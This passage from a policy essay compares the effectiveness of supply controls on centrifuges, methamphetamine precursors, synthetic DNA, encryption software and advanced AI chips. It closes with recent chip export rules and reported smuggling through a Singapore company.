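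Kemp supports this with the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and with studies that the US and British governments once kept secret. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only "a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. In the MIT News interview *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. If that is right, the barrier was already falling when the NSG was new and was gone before its members agreed on the dual-use list.

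American officials had early warning of the problem. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a report by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US nuclear programme. The company thought that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly develop a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

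That qualification matters because defenders of export controls mostly argue that the controls delay a programme, which is useful if it gives inspectors time to find the programme or diplomats time to end it. Blackford took this position nine years before Kemp's article, but conceded that the delay might not always be long enough.

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues more broadly that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers act as a cartel, and that suppliers find it harder to cooperate when great powers compete. A review published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, summarises the historical pattern: countries seeking nuclear weapons were more successful at getting foreign support early in the Cold War than during the détente of its later years or after it ended.

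Gheorghe and Kemp can both be right, because Gheorghe's argument is about countries looking for foreign help and Kemp's is about whether they could manage without it. If both are right, a cartel would hold back countries that can't run a centrifuge programme of their own and have little effect on the rest. Kemp accepts part of this in the MIT interview, saying that managing research and development is still hard, that their own institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

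Kemp treats these as exceptions, but they are important because both governments wanted weapons. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges independently and never built a bomb. The number of countries that could make centrifuges is therefore weak evidence of how well export controls work against the far fewer countries trying to make weapons.

Nobody has a good estimate of the delay in years. Iran began work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s but did not start enriching uranium at Natanz until 2006. Export controls probably account for some of those two decades, but so do war, diplomacy and engineering trouble, and there is no reliable way to separate their effects. Kemp's evidence makes it unrealistic to expect controls to stop a competent state permanently, but it does less to undermine the claim that they delay a badly organised one.

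### Drug ingredients

Researchers have much better data on methamphetamine, because people buy it every day and some of them end up in hospital or under arrest. Its makers produce it from precursor chemicals that also have legitimate uses, for example in cold medicines. In mid-1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors used to make the drug in the country.

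Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared monthly figures from before and after the shutdown. They used records of the drug's price and purity, along with hospital, treatment and arrest records, many of them from California. The shutdown hit the national supply, so they had no unaffected part of the country to compare against. Their argument that the shutdown caused the changes therefore relies on timing. Use had been rising, and then several separate sets of records changed abruptly at about the same time.

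| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
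| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

The share of arrested people who had used methamphetamine also fell by 55%. These are very large effects for a drug control. Pollack welcomed the study in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* because researchers rarely get real evidence about whether supply-side enforcement works.

Judged by price alone, the effect of the shutdown seemed to be over by the end of 1995, but hospital admissions took about another year to recover. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, even at the height of the shortage, so the shutdown achieved little if its purpose was to reduce those crimes.

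A temporary effect can still be valuable. Suppose that hospital admissions fell by half at once and then climbed back at a steady rate over 18 months. The average reduction would be 25%, so the total saving would equal about four and a half months of normal admissions:

0.25 × 18 months = 4.5 months

The real recovery was less regular than this, and the calculation ignores the earlier upward trend. Including that trend would make the saving larger. The calculation still shows that a control can achieve something even if the market later recovers.

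The shutdown worked so well because the supply of precursors was a chokepoint, a stage that most producers depended on and only a few companies controlled. Dobkin and Nicosia reach this conclusion in a passage that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*. They thought the success would be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are less centralised. The success ended because methamphetamine producers found other sources. Many who had relied on ephedrine could switch to pseudoephedrine, a closely related ingredient of cold medicines that US law then controlled less tightly.

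In the 2000s, states targeted that substitute by restricting how pharmacies sold the medicines. Because the state laws began at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one, a stronger design than the before-and-after comparison for 1995. They estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no evidence that people used less of the drug.

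Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker got a similar result for a stricter law, which required a prescription for the medicines. To estimate what would have happened without the law, they used a "synthetic counterfactual", a weighted combination of other places chosen to resemble the one under study. They concluded that prescription-only laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on the drug's price and thought that production might move out of state.

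This is a fairly pure case of displacement. Judged by the number of laboratories, the laws succeeded, and having fewer home laboratories was a benefit because they can burn or poison the people around them. But users could apparently get as much of the drug as before from other producers, whom a pharmacy rule did not affect.

### Synthetic DNA

Biologists often need a particular piece of DNA, and many buy it from a company. The customer sends the sequence (the order of the chemical units, called nucleotides), and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Some laboratories instead make DNA on site with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer.

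A company that screens its orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether the purchase has a legitimate purpose. A match leads to a closer look rather than automatic refusal, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have good reason to want part of a virus. The company can then fill the order, or refuse it and report it.

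Many of the sequences themselves are public. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the US health department's preparedness office, gives the open availability of genetic data as one reason to worry about misuse. But a sequence in a database can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material, and screening acts at that step. (Proposals to withhold biological data from AI models would restrict the information instead.)

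Unlike buyers under the NRC's system, buyers of synthetic DNA usually have no government licence to show, so the seller has to screen both the order and the customer. The government decides which sellers are doing this well enough.

US rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA began as voluntary guidance in 2010, which the government finished revising in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the White House issued a framework that tied screening to federal research money. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines for making it, from suppliers that followed the framework. A presidential order of May 2025 then told agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left the rules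 uncertain for well over a year.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats.) People and institutions with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

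- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The biggest change from 2024 is that suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. NIST will set the standards, verify the screening systems and run tests in which its staff pose as malicious customers, much as GAO did with radioactive sources. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years, and the violation can count against their institution.

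The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it binds only those who receive federal money. Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. NTI expects that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Companies that screen then have to compete with cheaper ones that don't, which helps explain why major US synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole market.

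Two bipartisan bills are before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. NTI wants lawmakers to merge them into one that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whoever the buyer is. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials supported a June 2026 open letter that also called for mandatory screening. A statute would also be more durable than the November policy, which a later president can revise.

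Even a complete American law would still leave the problem of suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that the United States could spread screening by making it a condition of selling to American customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* similarly argues that companies that refuse to comply would lose access to the world's largest synthesis market. This should give companies an incentive to screen unless they can do without American business.

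*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Joshua, Janika and Tessa of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, proposes a target for 2030 that more than 80% of providers screen both orders and customers. The target would allow nearly a fifth of providers to go without full screening, and a determined buyer needs only one of them to fill the order. The plan therefore also calls for enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which providers might do so.

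Nobody has measured whether DNA screening produces denial, delay or displacement. NIST's tests should show how often a supplier catches a dangerous order, but they won't show what a real buyer does after a refusal.

### How long the effects lasted

| Control | Result | How long it lasted | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear export controls | Delay for some states | Not measured; possibly years | Khan's network; centrifuges built at home |
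| 1995 precursor shutdown | A sharp, temporary fall in use | 4 months for price; about 18 for most other measures | Other sources of precursors |
| Later limits on cold medicines | Fewer laboratories; no measured fall in use | No measured effect on use | Producers outside the laws' reach |
| DNA screening | Unknown | Unknown | Possible substitutes: unscreened suppliers and benchtop machines |

The effects of supply controls seem to last about as long as it takes to find or build a substitute. A methamphetamine producer who lost a supplier could find another source of a common chemical within months. A government that couldn't buy an enrichment plant had to organise an engineering programme or find a smuggler who could supply one, which took much longer. When states restricted cold medicines, alternative producers were already in business, and the restrictions had no measurable effect on methamphetamine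 use.

Governments have often extended the control to the substitute, usually after people had begun using it. The NSG began controlling dual-use goods after Iraq's nuclear programme was discovered, and added a catch-all provision after the Khan network was exposed. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* criticises policymakers for reacting to new smuggling methods instead of anticipating them.

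The new DNA policy tries to act earlier in at least one respect. Benchtop synthesizers could let a laboratory bypass commercial suppliers, so the policy requires the machines to run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This requirement also covers only machines bought under the federal rules, and a privately funded laboratory can still buy one that doesn't meet it.

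## Why information is harder to license than material

Whether a government licenses centrifuges, cold medicines or radioactive sources, it relies on the same argument, which has five premises:

1. People who want to do the harm need the item.
2. Only a few suppliers provide it, and the licensing authority can make them obey.
3. Officials can count and check what each holder has.
4. Passing the item on doesn't multiply it, because whoever gives it away no longer has it.
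5. Substitutes for the item, and ways of managing with less of it, arrive slowly.

If all five are true, restricting the item delays the spread of the ability to do harm. Anyone without a licence has to deceive a supplier, steal the item or find another method, and all of these take time. The argument supports only a delay, because people will eventually find a substitute.

Any one of the five premises can fail while the others hold. If people can do the harm without the item, even a control that works perfectly may not protect anyone. The NRC could track every radioactive source in the country without hindering a bomber who uses only ordinary explosives.

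If regulators can't reach some suppliers, buyers will go to them, as Khan's network did when it got centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. Licensing then slows only the buyers who can't find such a supplier.

Officials who can't count holdings can still turn away a suspicious buyer, but they can't tell whether an approved buyer has resold the item or whether three small customers are really one person, so they have to rely on buyers to be honest.

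If passing the item on multiplies it, the control works until the first leak and hardly at all afterwards.

If substitutes arrive quickly, a control on supply works at first and then weakens, as happened with methamphetamine after 1995. A limit on chips also weakens if developers learn to train the same model with fewer of them.

### How uranium and sealed sources fare

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so a control that covers both meets the first premise. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and a country that gives away a kilogram has a kilogram less. Klyman and Piliero (2024) add in *AI and the A-bomb* that outsiders can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border.

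The premises about suppliers and substitutes are less secure. If Kemp is right that almost any state could build a basic centrifuge unaided, a competent government can become its own supplier. Both premises still hold for a terrorist group, which can't realistically run an enrichment plant, so a control may work better against terrorists than against states.

A sealed radioactive source is also fairly well suited to licensing. A dirty bomb needs radioactive material, though several kinds would do. The source can't multiply, and it weakens as the material decays. Better rules could fix the weaknesses GAO exposed, which were paper licences and uncounted Category 3 purchases. Much of the difficulty of licensing information comes from the information itself, and better paperwork can't remove it.

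### A source that duplicates itself

Suppose that whenever the well-logging company in Indiana lent someone its radioactive source, the borrower got a complete copy and the company kept the original. The borrower could then lend out that copy in the same way.

If radioactive sources could be copied, and everyone who had one gave a copy to one new person each month, a single source would become two after a month, four after two months and 4,096 after a year. Most of the NRC's system would stop working. Suppliers' checks on buyers would be useless, because any holder could supply copies. If officials confiscated the original, the copies would remain. The aggregation rule would make no sense, because a person with one source could have a hundred within days.

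A small rate of failure would also matter much more. Suppose 100 companies have licences, and each has a 1% chance per year of letting its source reach the wrong person. With ordinary sources, the expected loss is one source a year, and 99 remain under control. With self-duplicating ones, a single loss can supply everybody, and the chance of at least one in a year is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Economists call an ordinary source a rival good, because one person's use of it prevents another's. The imaginary source and a computer file are both non-rival. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that anyone who obtains data can replicate it at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the resulting difficulty of controlling a file after publication the "copy problem".

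A non-rival good can still be excludable, meaning that its holder can keep other people from using it. Secret recipes and the weights of closed models are examples. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026), which is about valuing company data, argues that contracts and access controls can even make data rival. That is reasonable for commercial purposes, since an exclusive licence is worth less once a second firm has the data. But a contract binds only the people who signed it, and a stolen copy works as well as a licensed one, so licensing a non-rival good can succeed only by preventing the first leak.

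### The attempt to license encryption

The United States spent decades trying to control the spread of encryption software, a non-rival good. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

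After the Second World War, encryption was almost entirely a military technology. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, describe how this changed in the 1970s, when IBM helped produce a public encryption standard and academics developed the methods that now protect internet commerce. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on research and publication. A committee that studied the question proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers.

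The government could still control exports. It classed encryption as a munition, so a company generally needed the State Department's permission to sell it abroad. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body unrelated to the nuclear regulator, explained the purpose of these controls in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and monitor what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more and more communications in the long run.

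In 1992, the US government agreed to approve mass-market software for export more easily if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. By January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could find such a key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer. The machine tried about 830,000 keys a second, so trying every possible key would have taken 15 days.

This was poor protection for a customer's credit card number. But even weak encryption could hinder the NSA if enough people used it. Diffie and Landau explain that an agency scanning the world's communications has only a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message.

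#### PGP and Bernstein

Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their messages. After PGP appeared on the internet, where Zimmermann said other people had put it, federal prosecutors began investigating him in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* reports that the government dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. A conviction could have meant 51 months in prison, but it would not have removed the copies of PGP already on people's computers.

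Critics also pointed out that anyone could legally send the same code abroad on paper. The rules treated a printed page differently from a floppy disk, though a typist could copy the code from the page to a disk.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules. They covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short, fixed-length output. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and wrote a program called Snuffle to show how to build encryption around a hash function. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and didn't include a hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything on its own. The State Department still told Bernstein that he would need a licence to publish it.

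Bernstein sued and won in the trial court. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one, that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The majority replied that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for machines, and that the code's practical use didn't remove its protection as speech.

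The judges also objected to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence for any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit no longer applied if they referred the application to the president, and no court could review the decision. A scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and judicial review might have fared better.

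The ruling never became a lasting precedent. According to Diffie and Landau, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The government then changed its rules and persuaded the court that nothing was left to decide. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* adds that other courts had disagreed about such challenges, depending on whether they saw the code mainly as expression or as a working tool.

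It is also hard to argue from the case that AI developers have a right to publish weights. The judges took no position on object code, the machine-readable version of a program, and weights resemble object code more than source code because people can't read them.

#### How the rules ended

The government had also looked for a compromise in key escrow, which would let people use strong encryption while a third party kept a spare key that officials could obtain. Industry and civil liberties groups opposed this, and New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* judges that the evidence against it was overwhelming by 1997.

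The export rules loosened in stages:

- In late 1996, the president moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which allowed 56-bit exports if the maker promised to add a way of recovering keys.
- In 1998, the government dropped that condition.
- In January 2000, it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to seven countries that it listed as supporters of terrorism.
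- Later in 2000, it eased exports to 23 countries further.

Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the change. Internet commerce needed encryption, and foreign software companies were becoming stronger competitors. Programmers around the world were sharing open-source software, and anyone could add encryption to it. The US government also wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with good security, but its own export rules discouraged companies from making them. Encryption, which had mattered mainly to armies, had gained millions of civilian users and a large industry.

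#### What the controls delayed

Before the export rules ended, the National Research Council examined whether they had worked, and it partly agreed with both sides. Critics cited a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The council noted that most customers wanted encryption built into ordinary software, which hardly any foreign company offered. American companies dominated that market, so the rules had slowed the use of encryption around the world.

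The council was cautious about crediting the controls for the low use of encryption abroad. Few Americans used it either, though they could legally buy it, so lack of interest was probably part of the reason.

Diffie and Landau think the encryption controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. That probably gives the controls too much credit, because few people outside governments wanted encryption for much of that time. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the controls as increasingly ineffective at stopping encryption from spreading in the final decade.

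The delay also mostly affected people who would use encryption only if it came with their software. Major foreign powers, among the NSA's most important targets, had their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable, and anyone sufficiently motivated could download PGP. Delaying everyone else was useful to an agency that wanted to read as much traffic as possible, but it would be a poor result for a control meant to stop a few determined attackers.

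Americans got weaker security as well. Companies disliked making two versions of a product, so many sold the exportable one at home. Netscape sold a stronger version of its web browser in American shops, but the 40-bit version was easier to download and far more Americans used it. Some websites still supported weak encryption after the law no longer required it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that in 2015, 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites still supported a 1990s export-grade method, which left them open to attack.

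Encryption met the premise of necessity, since anyone who wanted to send private messages over a network that others could tap needed it. It fit the other four premises less well. Officials couldn't count copies, because a disk holding encryption software looked like any other disk and every copy could produce more. The controls still caused some delay because, for a time, a few American companies made the convenient products and nobody else had good substitutes. A government can slow the spread of a non-rival good if most people can use it only through a service that is rival or controlled by a few providers.

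### Rating the parts of AI

AI combines physical equipment with information, so the answer differs from one part to another. Published weights here are those of open-weight models.

| | Needed for the harm? | Few suppliers, within reach? | Countable? | Stays single when passed on? | Substitutes slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly: training takes thousands, though running a model takes far fewer | Mostly: one company makes most of the advanced ones | Yes: they are objects, usually in large buildings | Yes: two people can't use the same computing time | Partly: new chipmakers need years, but better methods save chips sooner |
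| Closed weights | Partly: another model may do | Yes: only the developer and approved hosts have them | Partly: officials can list authorised copies but not stolen ones | No: a thief can copy the file | Partly: rivals can train something similar |
| Published weights | Partly: another model may do | No: anyone with a copy can supply more | No: private copies needn't leave a record | No: copying costs almost nothing | No: several developers publish similar models |
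| Training data | Partly: a model needs a lot, but seldom one particular set | Partly: much is public, but some has a single owner | Partly: size is easy to measure, but copies are hard to find | No: a buyer can keep the data and pass on a copy | Partly: ordinary text is replaceable, but rare laboratory results may not be |
| Published algorithms | Partly: training needs a method, but rarely one in particular | No: anyone who has read the paper can explain it | No: people carry them in their heads | No: a teacher still knows what they have taught | No: researchers keep finding alternatives |

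*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* made a similar comparison, rating each part of AI on how easy it is to detect, withhold and measure, and on how concentrated its supply is. It rated computing power high on all four and algorithms low or medium on each. It rated trained models high on concentration of supply, medium on how easy they are to withhold, and low on detection and measurement.

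The table rates closed and published model weights separately because closed weights have few holders, while published weights may have millions. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later take them back. The four properties don't cover whether restricting an item would prevent the harm or how long the effect would last. Chips do less well on those two questions, but they still do better than everything else in the table.

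### Comparing chips with uranium

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compared selling AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, called this "a lousy analogy", according to NDTV. Jinju Hong of Digital Today reports that Huang also rejected a comparison between computing power and enriched uranium. Both executives have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

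Chips are better compared to uranium than to weapons, because a chip is an ingredient. Klyman and Piliero accept part of this comparison. They agree that making a bomb and training an advanced model both take scarce physical inputs, and that few countries can produce either enriched uranium or the most advanced chips.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no true equivalent of enriched uranium, because smugglers already get chips past export controls and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. These are real weaknesses in chip controls, but they separate chips from uranium less sharply than the article suggests, because smugglers also sold centrifuges and countries learned to build them.

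Critics make a stronger argument when they stress how widely useful AI is. Tom's Hardware quotes Huang as saying that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family, which he wouldn't do with atomic bombs. Restricting all such chips would burden a great many people, but restricting only the most powerful ones could still work. The NRC already regulates smoke detectors and Category 1 sources differently, though both contain radioactive material. Still, the history of encryption suggests that controls on a technology become harder to maintain as more businesses need it.

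The lack of a clear line between civilian and military AI is a more practical problem. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium, whereas an AI system that helps chemists find drugs might also help someone make a nerve agent. The nuclear distinction is less clear than they imply, since centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, which gives them some evidence of its intentions. If they counted a developer's chips, they could estimate how much computing the developer can do, but not what the computing is for.

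AI Frontiers also argues that a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position immediately, while AI becomes more valuable gradually. This describes national power well, but it fits misuse less well. Someone who wants help with a particular attack needs a model good enough for that attack, and gains little from a better one.

The hardest difference to overcome is that information can be copied. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that safeguards modelled on nuclear inspections are no longer sufficient, because people can run capable open models on their own hardware, where nobody can see what they do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, add that even nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and were enforceable only because uranium is so hard to do without. They call nonproliferation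 "brittle" because it depends on one chokepoint, and would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on chip controls alone, though these controls can still be useful until they fail.

Copying also limits what even perfect control of chips could achieve. Every uranium bomb needs its own uranium, but a developer needs a great many chips only once, to train the model. If the developer then publishes the weights, ten million people can copy the model, and each needs only enough computing power to run it.

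## Chips: the part of AI supply most like a controlled material

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of chips, which only a few companies can supply. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, and AMD, also an American company, designs many of the rest. Both rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. This chokepoint is much harder to get around than the one for methamphetamine ingredients in 1995, because nobody can start making advanced chips within months.

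American law covers these chips even though they are made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over an item made in another country if the maker used certain American technology or software. For advanced chips, the rule applies whatever the destination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

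Large groups of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. The AI company xAI had about 230,000 chips in its Colossus fleet in June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants to keep the best chips from China. Nvidia's H200 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 230,000 H200s would need up to 161 megawatts, not counting cooling.

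Chips also go out of date. IFP finds that developers have used each recent generation to train leading models for about four years. A developer that depends on smuggled chips therefore has to keep smuggling new ones.

The comparison with radioactive material has limits. Colossus alone held nearly three times as many chips as there are Category 1 and 2 quantities of radioactive material in the United States, and chips have no equivalent of the NRC's tracking system. The US government also licenses only some chip exports, so an American company can buy as many chips as it can afford without needing permission.

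### How a chip export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. Whether a chip needs one depends mainly on a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length of the number makes the results comparable. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, an unofficial specification sheet, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives:

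1,979 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers the H200 does half as many operations, but its score is almost the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets the main threshold at 4,800, and the H200 scores more than three times that.

A chip that scores as little as 1,600 also falls under the strictest controls if it packs that performance into a small area. To test this, BIS divides the TPP by the chip's area in square millimetres and sets the limit at 5.92. The H200 scores 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19. Without this test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several that each scored under 4,800, and the buyer could wire them together. The NRC's aggregation rule has a similar purpose. (IFP says the H200 exceeds the thresholds almost tenfold, which is right if one starts from 1,600.)

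Under the 2023 rule, exporters need a licence to send these chips to countries on several US lists, with exceptions for some close allies. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo and approve most others. The presumption of refusal also covers foreign subsidiaries of companies based in the embargoed countries, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

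The seller has to look into the buyer too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes "red flags", warning signs that a customer may be hiding something, and added five in 2023. Chip factories have a similar duty under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). If a designer that BIS hasn't approved orders an advanced chip, the factory must presume the chip needs a licence unless it can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips from TSMC through a front company.

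### Four years of changing rules

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS required licences to send advanced chips and some chipmaking machines to China |
| October 2023 | BIS widened the range of chips, added more countries and covered Chinese-owned buyers abroad |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing, with caps for most countries and controls on some closed weights |
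| May 2025 | The new administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | BIS began to consider H200 sales to China case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS restricted rented access, added five countries and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Nvidia repeatedly designed chips to fall just within the rules. The 2022 threshold covered only chips that also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower connections. BIS dropped that criterion in 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits. The government later required a licence for the H20 too. These designs were legal, but like GAO's orders just below Category 2, they took advantage of a known threshold.

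The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these attempts. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes its three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Most other countries faced a cap that they could raise by agreement with Washington or by meeting strict security standards.

The rule also required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about 17 times the 6 × 10²⁴ in the worked example at the start. Nobody could send such weights to an embargoed country. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the top tier could store them, in data centres with approved security. Open-weight models were exempt. The distinction was sensible because a closed model's developer can still prevent the first leak.

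Seven Republican senators objected that the caps would push countries towards "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes. Under the next administration, BIS itself called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The administration abandoned it just before most of its requirements were due to begin, so nobody knows how well a licence for weights would have worked.

The policy on H200s went the other way and loosened an existing control. As the Federal Register (2026) sets out, BIS no longer presumes that it will refuse to let American exporters send China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The H200 qualifies on both counts. An exporter must certify, among other things, that:

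- American customers won't have to wait longer for chips;
- total shipments to China won't exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment.

The laboratory can confirm what the chips do, though there was never much doubt about that. The promise about who will use them is harder to check, and resembles the end-use assurances that Khan's customers gave. Introl's *Trump Lets Nvidia Sell H200 Chips to China for 25% Revenue Cut* reports that the government also demanded a quarter of the revenue.

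### Smuggled chips

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this Huang's first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

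The senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) draws on New York Times reporting to describe how Megaspeed became a large buyer. Late in 2023, three weeks after the US government blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which its suppliers could sell to it without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper.

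GAO's fake companies had to obtain or forge a licence before they could order anything. A company in Megaspeed's position did not need one, so no official had to visit it or read an application. That left the checking to Nvidia and the firms that sold its chips.

Nvidia eventually became suspicious. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports Huang's account of a site visit where Megaspeed wouldn't let Nvidia's staff inspect servers still in their boxes. Nvidia then put the company on a no-ship list. According to McGuire, Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

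This was possible because Nvidia sells many of its chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres. Very few companies supply new chips, but a great many can resell them once they leave Nvidia. McGuire also points out that American rules don't stop anyone from selling AI chips to a Chinese company's affiliate inside the United States. An export licence matters only when the chips cross the border, and by then the affiliate already has them.

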